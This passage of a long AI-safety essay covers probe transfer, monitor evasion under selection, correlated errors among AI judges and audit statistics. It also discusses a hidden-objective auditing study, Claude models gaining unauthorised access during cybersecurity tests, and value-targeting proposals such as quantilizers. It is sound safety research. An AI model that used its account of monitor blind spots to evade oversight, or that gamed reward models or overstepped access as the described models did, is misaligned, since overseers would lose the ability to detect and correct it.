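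Probes transferred poorly to GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model from outside the pool. The transferred mathematics probe scored close to chance, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached about 0.785, so the model held the information in a form that the other models' probes could not use. This may be partly because GPT-OSS was the only model in that test that routes each token through a few specialised subnetworks. The low score on BeaverTails is weaker evidence of poor transfer, because only about 1.5% of the model's responses were unsafe, or roughly three in a test set of 200.

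Transfer also failed inside the pool on one version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Every probe transferred to Llama-3.2-3B performed near chance, although the model's own probe worked well. Probes generally transferred worse to models that answered fewer questions correctly. On general-knowledge questions, a probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters reached 0.948 on one with 70 billion, close to the 0.960 of the larger model's own probe, but transfer from the larger model to the smaller one was near chance.

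Probes did even worse when both the model and the data changed, with safety probes carried from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat on a new model falling to 0.651. Bakker and Louizos also found larger losses when they counted the cases a probe caught at a 10% false positive rate, which is already far higher than most developers would accept. None of their tasks involved deception, and another AI model produced their safety labels. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), an earlier test on much smaller models, had similarly mixed results. Its transferred probes worked reasonably well on most datasets but poorly on code and language identification until the researchers retrained them.

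Typical models converge enough to save a developer much of the work of building a monitor. But a developer who reuses a probe on a new model without testing it assumes that the new model is typical. Checking this assumption requires labelled examples from the new model, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Accidents and selected failures

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of deceptive responses on typical data. If deception arises by accident and independently of the monitor, the monitor should catch about 90% of future cases on similar data. The developer can then find the cause and retrain, so in a low-stakes setting the missed 10% does little harm. Average-case convergence is very useful here because a probe that reads roughly the right concept will catch many failures that nobody anticipated when training it.

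Selection can undo a monitor's high catch rate even without an adversary. Suppose a model in training has 1,000 separate deceptive habits and the monitor detects 900. The developer removes those 900 and releases the model with the other 100, all of which the monitor misses. The catch rate has fallen from 90% to zero, although the probe and the concept it reads haven't changed. A second monitor with the same initial catch rate, kept out of this process, would catch about 90 of the remaining 100 if its misses were independent of the first monitor's. This is a good reason for developers to hold one back.

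*The Truth Was Never Gone* reviews past work in which monitors became much less reliable once training rewarded a model for evading them. Similarly, a search for metamers found inputs on which networks disagreed, even though they agreed almost perfectly on typical images. A monitor's catch rate on a test set is an average over inputs chosen without regard to the monitor, so it offers no assurance about inputs that a person or training process selected because the monitor misses them.

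### Overseers that make the same mistakes

The example of the second monitor assumed that the two monitors' misses are independent. Convergence makes that assumption less plausible, which matters more as AI systems take over checking other AI systems.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far language models share mistakes. Two very accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

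κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the observed agreement, based on the probabilities each model gives to the possible answers, and c_exp is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracy. A κ of 0 means the models' mistakes are unrelated, and a κ of 1 means the models always agree.

Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions and both be wrong on 1%. With a κ of 0.5, they agree on 91% and are both wrong on 5.5%. A model that checks the other's answers against its own would then miss 55% of the other's errors, instead of 10%.

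Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so question difficulty does not explain the trend.

More accurate models also make fewer mistakes, which can outweigh the overlap between their mistakes. If both models in the example improve to 99% accuracy while κ rises to 0.8, they are both wrong on only 0.8% of questions. Far fewer errors go undetected in total, but the overseer now misses 80% of those that occur. Systems can therefore become safer overall even as this kind of convergence makes each additional AI overseer less useful.

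Similarity also affects how models grade each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-form answers from 39 others without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Preventing a model from judging its own work is therefore not enough to remove this bias.

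Later studies found that adding judges helps much less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation φ of 0.391 between the errors of nine AI judges. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

This number cannot exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6, however large the panel is, as long as the average correlation stays the same. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

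Using judges from different companies may not make their errors less correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found judges from different providers to be about as correlated as judges from the same one, and allowing for shared errors changed the conclusion in up to 28% of its comparisons. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Some correlation is unavoidable for both people and models, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong at once.

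Some apparent shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, or questions on which people disagree. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge. It lists disagreement between human raters as one possible cause, but could not separate it from the others. Flawed or disputed answers probably explain some of the overlap in errors, but are unlikely to explain why judges prefer models that resemble them.

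Averaging many judges' scores removes the errors peculiar to each, but *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that it cannot correct an error that they all make. A developer who wants independent checks needs different kinds of evidence, such as a record of what an agent did, a computer-checked proof or a person with other information. Diversity also helped in training experiments by Goel and colleagues, where a strong model learning from a weaker model's labels improved more when the two had initially made different mistakes.

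### What a clean sample establishes

An audit can try to estimate how often a model does something or to rule out that it ever does. Random testing is good at estimating rates, and the arithmetic is simple. If a model fails independently with probability p on each input, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np). This drops to 5% when np is about 3, since e⁻³ ≈ 0.05. So after n tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that

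p ≤ 3/n.

By the rule of three, 100,000 samples without a failure put an upper bound of 0.00003 on the failure rate, which still allows 30,000 failures in a billion uses. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot distinguish between these cases.

The rule assumes that the samples resemble the inputs in use. With 100,000 clean samples, the bound on failures in a billion uses is 30,000, but it rises to 3 million if failing inputs could be 100 times as common in use as in the samples. The rule also assumes that the check catches every failure. If it catches only a share r of them, the bound on the failure rate becomes 3/(nr), where n is the number of clean samples. For a monitor that catches 57% of failures, 100,000 clean samples give a bound of about 53,000 failures in a billion uses.

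A recent investigation shows how hard it is to establish r. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Its search for relevant transcripts had missed some, and staff found the fourth case while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation group.

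Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known cases again and no others as severe. This is encouraging, but four cases make a small test. A scan that catches only half of such cases would still find all four about 6% of the time. The known cases may also have been easier to find, because the designers of the scan knew what they looked like. In addition, a Claude model reviewing Claude transcripts may share the blind spots of the model it reviews.

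### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

Researchers need more information from each sample than whether the model failed if they want to learn about failures too rare to appear in a test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), from Anthropic, uses a query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that a single response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This can be one in a million, too low to show up in a few answers, but researchers can often calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each token.

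The method tracks how the largest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of extremes such as record floods, suggests that the logarithm of this probability should shrink by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁹ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk from 9 to 6, a factor of two thirds. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of 10⁻⁴, and the worst of a million about 10^(−1.8), or one in 60. A developer who had tested only 1,000 queries would have reason to expect the behaviour soon after release.

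The researchers reported useful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The forecasts depend on the test queries resembling later ones, so the researchers suggest drawing them from past usage or a small trial release. They also compare forecasting with deliberate search, which can find failures too rare to matter in practice and can miss real ones if it targets the wrong queries.

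Forecasting works when rare failures are the extreme end of a gradual trend. A model slightly inclined to give dangerous advice will show some of that inclination on many queries. But if a model misbehaves only when it sees a particular phrase, the other queries may all have elicitation probabilities near zero, and no curve fitted to them would reveal the phrase.

The Alignment Research Center's low-probability estimation, introduced in the previous section, tries to do better by using the network's internal values. In 2024, the Center's Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate how often small language models would produce a given rare token. One approach fits a probability distribution to the models' logits on ordinary inputs, then calculates how often the rare token would have the highest logit under that distribution, even if it never did in the sample. This approach outperformed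 plain sampling but not importance sampling. Both methods need an exact description of the input distribution, which nobody has for the public's use of a chatbot.

### Looking for a hidden objective

Some audits look for the cause of failures instead of counting them. If auditors could find out that a model is pursuing a goal its developers did not intend, they could predict misbehaviour on inputs they never tested.

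To test whether auditors can do this, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective in 2025 and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the objective. The model had learned to do whatever it predicted would score well with reward models, the systems that rate responses during training, even where those ratings were known to be flawed. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it.

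One method that worked was to split the model's activations into features and search for those with relevant human-readable descriptions. The auditors could recognise these features because the model's concept of a reward model's bias was close enough to their own. An objective built on concepts that people lack would be much harder to find this way, although the auditors might still notice its effects on behaviour or its origin in the training data.

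More recent work has tried to automate the reading of activations with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations in plain words. The MINT Research newsletter *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes a study in which Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues tested such oracles on seven model variants with planted quirks. The oracles did significantly worse when the researchers had no safe earlier version of the model to build them from. A plausible reason is that an oracle built from the quirky model has the same quirk and so does not flag it as unusual, which would be an extreme case of shared blind spots.

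The quirks in that study were fully expressed, so its results are weak evidence about objectives that affect behavior only in rare situations. Planting objectives is still the best available way to measure how often an audit succeeds. If auditors found 20 out of 20 planted objectives, one could be 95% confident that they would find at least 86% of objectives of the same kind. No number of tests with planted objectives can show whether objectives that arise on their own in training are of the same kind.

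### What present evidence can rule out

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the most detailed public attempt to argue from such evidence that a company's models are safe enough. It treats pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour in most situations, separately from context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in some. This distinction is close to the one between average-case and worst-case failure over inputs. The report calls unknown severe pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", but for the context-dependent kind it argues only that the expected harm is low and that safeguards would probably limit it.

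Part of the case for the stronger claim is that Anthropic looked for misalignment and did not find it. *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's commentary, describes this as taking absence of evidence for evidence of absence. That can be reasonable, depending on how likely the search was to find misalignment if it existed. If one starts with a 10% suspicion that a model is misaligned, and an audit would detect misalignment 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the suspicion to about 1%. If the audit would detect it only 20% of the time, the suspicion falls to about 8%. Pervasive misalignment should be fairly easy to detect unless the model hides it, but context-dependent misalignment may never appear in the tests. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

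METR reviewed the argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

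The review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR did not test the models for it. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact passages, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

According to METR's assessment, the main reason for confidence in mid-2026 was that the models could not yet do enough damage. That reason does not depend on whether the models share our concepts or whether anyone can read those concepts reliably. It will weaken as models become more capable, so more of the assurance will have to come from monitors and audits.

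## Using a learned concept of human values as a target

Wentworth has proposed a more ambitious use for a model's concepts than monitoring what the model does. If a model has learned the human concept of what is good, developers could find that concept and make it the system's goal. They would then not have to write down what people value, which nobody knows how to do. But the concept would have to be right about whichever plan the system finds when it searches for high scores, which is much harder than being right about a sample of typical plans.

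### Turning a concept into a goal

Wentworth's *Alignment by Default* (2020) considers whether fairly ordinary training could do this. A developer first trains a model to predict a huge amount of data about the world. Much of it concerns people, so a good predictor needs some concept of what they want. The developer then trains the model on a much smaller set of examples that people have labelled good or bad. If the model already has a simple concept that fits the labels, this training should lead it to use that concept instead of learning a new one.

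But the labels will contain mistakes. A model that predicts people well also has a concept of how people label things, mistakes included, and that concept fits the labels better than real goodness does. Training for the best fit therefore favours the wrong concept, much as it favours the human simulator in the vault example.

Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) relies less on labels. It assumes that a capable system contains a general-purpose search, a component that takes a goal as input and looks for plans to achieve it. The search would need to accept many different goals because large tasks break down into smaller ones. Planning a trip, for example, involves finding a flight and then a hotel. Developers who could read the system's internals well enough would find the search and the concept of human values, then make that concept the search's goal. Wentworth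 calls this retargeting the search.

Either part could be missing. A commenter under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* expects training to produce a patchwork of many optimisation habits, with no single search to retarget. Yudkowsky doubts that machine learning can reliably point an AI at any goal its builders choose, even if the AI has the right concept. He guesses that this doubt accounts for more of his disagreement with Wentworth than alien concepts do. Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect training to do this either, and gave retargeting as one example of what might work instead. So by 2024 neither of them expected the labelling step in the 2020 proposal to be reliable.

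### The things people care about

Wentworth thinks it at least 85% likely that the things people care about, such as friends, forests and having work, are natural abstractions. He is less sure about "human values" themselves, meaning how much each of these things matters and what people would choose when these things conflict. A system could have excellent concepts of forests and jobs but no concept that settles whether people would, on reflection, clear a particular forest to create jobs.

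Yudkowsky's objection is mainly about values. He would not be surprised to find a distinct concept of electrons in an AI. He expects an AI's concepts to differ more from ours when they are about actions, and most when they are reflective, meaning that their boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, whether a proof is easy to understand depends on who has to understand it, and an AI with nothing like effort may have no such concept. He considers human values heavily reflective. Another commenter gives the examples that people care about their own happiness and pain and want some control over their own futures. By contrast, a robot built to minimise the amount of blue in the world has a goal that involves almost no reflection.

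A year and a half later, Wentworth responded that "easy for a human to understand" may still be a natural concept for any mind that has to predict humans. He wouldn't expect an AI to use the concept in its own thinking as people do, but retargeting only requires that the concept be present and that developers can find it. Another commenter makes a similar case for values themselves, arguing that people behave enough like agents with goals that modelling those goals is an efficient way to predict them. Modelling the values that people would reach after more thought helps too, much as knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps a teacher predict students' mistakes.

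This is a reasonable argument that a capable model will have some concept of human values, but a weaker argument that there is only one such concept, because several can predict behaviour equally well. One commenter compares people to a thermostat. We can say that a thermostat "wants" its sensor, the room, or the whole world to be at 20 degrees, and all three descriptions fit what it does. A powerful system would act very differently depending on which one it adopted. If it adopted the first, it could warm the sensor and leave the room cold. Similarly, someone who drives to work may want above all to survive and misjudge the risk of a crash, or may judge the risk correctly and want other things as well. Both descriptions can predict that the person drives to work, but they can have different implications for how the person should live.

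A second commenter replies that people use more than behaviour to work out what someone wants. Human evolution and brain structure are also informative, for instance. This evidence narrows the possible answers, but nobody has shown that it leaves only one.

### One bad option in a million

Suppose the model does have a good concept of human values, and a system must choose one of a million plans. The plans' true values are spread evenly between 0, the worst, and 1. The learned concept gives every plan its exact true value except the worst plan, which it scores slightly above all the others.

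The average error is about one in a million, and the correlation between scores and true values is above 0.9999. A test on 10,000 random plans would almost certainly miss the bad one. A monitor with this concept would misjudge only about one in a million plans that someone else had chosen without regard to the concept.

A system that picks the plan with the highest score will choose the worst plan every time. Choosing at random would be better, with an average value of 0.5. When the concept is used as a monitor, some other process usually determines which plans come up, but when it is used as a target, the system searches for the plan that the concept scores highest. Overrating a plan therefore makes the system more likely to choose it, even without an adversary.

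Some errors do less damage. If the plans' true values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best of a million plans has a value of about 4.86 on average. One learned concept might make a small, independent, normally distributed error on every plan. Another might be exactly right about all but one randomly chosen plan, which it overrates by 100.

| | Small errors on every plan | One large error |
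|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.08 | 0.0001 |
| Average true value of the chosen plan | 4.84 | 0 |

The second concept's mean absolute error is about 800 times smaller than the first's, but searching with it is worthless because the highest-scoring plan is effectively random. Searching with the first concept loses almost no value.

A target only has to be roughly right about the inputs it scores highest, which random tests almost never include. Developers could search for the highest-scoring input and examine it, but this helps only if people can tell when that input is bad.

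Experiments on images suggest that learned concepts have large errors of this kind. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* points out that an image optimised to be as apple-like as possible according to a standard classifier departs from what people mean by an apple, so the problem is not limited to attacks that make a classifier label an apple a "toaster". A concept of goodness is harder to test than a concept of an apple, because people can recognise a bad picture of an apple at a glance.

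A commenter under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes how the problem could get worse after release. An AI whose concepts are very unlike ours may still predict accurately whether a person in the room will approve of a plan, and the person's reaction shows whether the prediction was right. But if the AI acts where no person is available, "would a human accept this?" becomes hypothetical, and the answer depends entirely on whatever the AI learned to use in place of a real person.

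### Quantilizers and other limits on search

If the harm comes from searching too hard, one can limit the search, and Jessica Taylor proposed a precise way to do so in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution of options, such as the plans competent people would come up with. It scores these options, keeps the top fraction q, and chooses among them at random.

The guarantee follows from the K-fold bound given earlier, with K equal to 1/q. Let γ(x) be the probability of option x under the trusted distribution, and let c(x) be its true cost, which is never negative. The options that the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of q, so it has to divide by q to make their probabilities add up to 1. No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so

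expected cost ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(x) c(x).

The sum is the average cost of an option drawn from the trusted distribution. The learned concept affects only which options the quantilizer keeps, so the bound holds no matter how wrong the concept is.

With q = 0.01, the expected cost is at most 100 times the trusted average. In the first example above, with a million equally likely plans, the quantilizer keeps 10,000 of them, including the overrated one. It chooses the worst plan with probability 1 in 10,000, whereas maximising the score chooses it with certainty. The average value of its choice is about 0.995, which is close to perfect.

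Quantilizers do well in that example because a plan in the top 1% is nearly as good as the best one. They lose more in the second example, where values follow a normal distribution and the average plan in the top 1% is worth about 2.67, against 4.86 for the best of a million. They lose even more when success is rare. If only one in a billion of the plans that people come up with would cure a certain disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would find a cure at most once in 10 million tries. It would need a q of about one in a billion to choose such a plan reliably, and the guarantee would then allow a billion times the trusted average cost.

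The bound also depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If people's own plans would cause a catastrophe once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause one in every 10,000. If the quantilizer chooses each of a plan's ten steps separately and the harm depends on how they combine, the factor of 100 applies ten times, and the bound grows to 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times the trusted average. Choosing the whole plan at once keeps the factor at 100, but then the system can do no better than the top 1% of whole human plans.

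Quantilizers are a good choice when ordinary human performance is nearly good enough and a moderate improvement is worth having. They help much less when people want AI to find plans that no human would think of, which is a large part of why anyone would give it a target to optimize.

A simpler way to limit optimisation is to consider 100 random plans and take the best. In the first example, this has about the same one-in-10,000 chance of choosing the bad plan, for a similar sacrifice. A human veto removes bad plans that people can recognise, but it doesn't protect against a plan that scores highly because it looks good to them.

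### Convergent evolution and the concept of goodness

These precautions would matter less if a learned concept of goodness had no large errors to find. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, posted by Jan Kulveit on 15 May 2026, argues that nobody yet knows whether that is true. Kulveit is a former physicist who works on complex systems and AI alignment at Charles University in Prague.

Kulveit draws an analogy with convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs evolved similar bodies from very different ancestors because they all had to swim fast without wasting energy. But the resemblance also depends on their having a backbone, since squid and octopuses hunt in the same water without one and look very different. Kulveit thinks the similarity between learners' concepts may likewise depend on some feature of the learners that nobody has noticed. He suggests that for image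 classifiers, one such feature is processing images at several resolutions, though later attacks defeated most of the robustness reported for that design.

Kulveit then applies this distinction to goodness. Some people believe that Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model from 2024, learned a fairly general concept of good. If that concept is truly natural, a capable enough learner trained on human data will come close to goodness. Handing important decisions to AI would then be safer, and refusing to do so could carry its own risks. Training a good system towards narrower goals might even make it worse. If the concept is only convergent, the learned version could agree with ours in a very large number of cases and still differ from it under strong optimisation. More reinforcement learning would then be dangerous, as would letting a good model design its successors. Kulveit says he doesn't know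 which is true.

Ordinary tests cannot easily distinguish the two possibilities, because the model would behave well on typical questions under either one. A more informative experiment would search for situations that one capable model rates as very good and another rates as very bad, then ask people to judge them. Reznik and colleagues searched in a similar way for images that two classifiers label differently. If long searches found only cases on which thoughtful people also disagree, that would be evidence for a natural concept of goodness. If they kept finding cases that people judge easily and at least one model gets wrong, Kulveit's worry would be justified.

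Commenters on his essay disagree about what would make goodness convergent. One argues that the pressures behind natural abstractions are close to universal, since every learner has to predict well with limited time and memory. This commenter would find a claim of convergence too weak to be interesting if it required learners to share much more than that, but still guesses that "good" is not a natural abstraction. Another thinks moral instincts evolved to help intelligent primates cooperate in large groups of mostly unrelated members. If so, human cultures should share a concept of good, but intelligent insects that lived in colonies might not.

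A reply to the second comment distinguishes moral instincts from moral concepts. Nobody is completely selfish or completely altruistic, yet people have clear concepts of both. A language model could therefore learn what people mean by "good" without sharing the instincts behind it. This seems right, and it makes a rough match between a model's concept and ours quite likely, since human writing is full of moral judgements. But a search for the highest-scoring plan needs more than a rough match. Another commenter asks how anyone could detect a mismatch before handing over control, and nobody in the thread answers.

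### Have models already learned it?

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad, suggests that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading models acquired a natural abstraction of what it means to be good and stopped merely mirroring human values. He had believed the opposite for years, mainly because game-playing systems such as AlphaZero showed that a machine can become a brilliant strategist without learning any morality. In a passage quoted in *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform*, he argues that a system could still have strategic ability without moral ability in principle, but that in practice the most efficient way to gain strategic ability is to learn nearly all human concepts, including the concept of good, and make them more coherent.

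Vals writes in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* that davidad believes some current systems would more likely than not stay aligned as they improved themselves. Gabriel Alfour argued against him in a January 2026 debate, *Dialogue*. Alfour holds that neither people nor language models have yet discovered a natural abstraction of good.

*Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* offers evidence for davidad's side. It finds that making models dishonest or evil takes fine-tuning, not just prompting. It also reports that models have become better at doing what developers intend as developers have applied more reinforcement learning. This bears directly on Kulveit's worry that strong optimisation, which includes reinforcement learning, will expose flaws in a model's concepts.

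This evidence is limited because reinforcement learning mostly optimises for tasks that developers can score. Good results show that the scores match the developers' intentions fairly well on those tasks, but they don't show what would happen if a system searched for the plan that its own concept of goodness rated highest. Even on ordinary tasks, scores and intentions sometimes differ, as with the agent that earned a higher score by faking a return label. Davidad's argument also has a gap, because making human concepts more coherent means changing them where they conflict, and people might not accept the changes.

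### Why shared concepts would not be enough

*An Ontology of Representations* argues that even if the optimists are right that capable learners converge on human concepts, this alone would not make alignment tractable. Current models' concepts may resemble ours only because people produced the training data. The resemblance would still be useful, but it could disappear if future systems learned mainly from their own experiments or from simulations. It would survive such a change if the structure of the world forced every learner towards the same concepts.

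The essay also draws on the history of physics, where better theories have often replaced concepts that worked well within a limited range. Newton's "mass" does not depend on speed, whereas the "relativistic mass" of older textbooks grows with it. At 1% of the speed of light the two differ by 0.005%, too little to matter for most purposes, but at 99% they differ by a factor of seven. A physicist who had measured only slow objects could not have told which concept a colleague was using.

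A commenter under Wentworth's comparison with Yudkowsky worries that very accurate prediction may require concepts quite different from ours. An AI could then understand human values the way an adult understands a four-year-old who divides the world into good people and evil people. The adult can predict what the child will say about the government, but would not run a country using the child's categories. Another commenter answers that better concepts sound like an advantage, and that such an AI could still work out what people would conclude after long thought. It probably could, but someone would still have to make the system act on that prediction, and the builders would have to specify which people, how long they think and what they know when they start. Each of those choices introduces another concept that a strong search could exploit.

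Wentworth gives about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is right that AI concepts will be alien where it matters. In that case, he expects nearly every technical approach to alignment to fail, including instruction-following and interpretability, and thinks a 99% chance of disaster would be a reasonable estimate. If natural abstractions do hold, these approaches could work, but developers would still have to find the right concept, connect it to the part of the system that plans, and make sure it stays accurate for the plans the system rates highest.
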